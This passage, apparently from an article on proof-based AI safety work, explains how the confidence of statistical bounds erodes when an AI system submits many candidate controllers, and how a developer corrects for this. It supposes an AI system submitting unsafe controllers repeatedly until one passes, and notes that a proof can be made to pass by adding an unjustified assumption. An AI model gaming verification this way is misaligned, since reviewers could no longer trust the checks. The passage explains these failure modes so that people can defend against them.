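Bounds that hold only with a certain confidence become less reliable as more candidates are tested. Suppose an AI system submits one unsafe controller after another, and a statistical test with fresh data wrongly passes each with probability 0.05. After 59 attempts, the probability that at least one has passed is 95 per cent. The developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted error probability among the attempts. For 1,000 attempts, each test may then be wrong with probability at most 0.00005, and a controller needs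 about 3.3 times as many failure-free simulation runs to pass. A bound that holds with certainty needs no such correction for any number of candidates.

Making proofs easier to produce also changes the work left to people. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the programme is funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. This matters for loose bounds because the easiest way to tighten one is to add an assumption. Assuming that the drone never develops a fault would lower its bound from 0.5 to 0, and the proof would pass every check.
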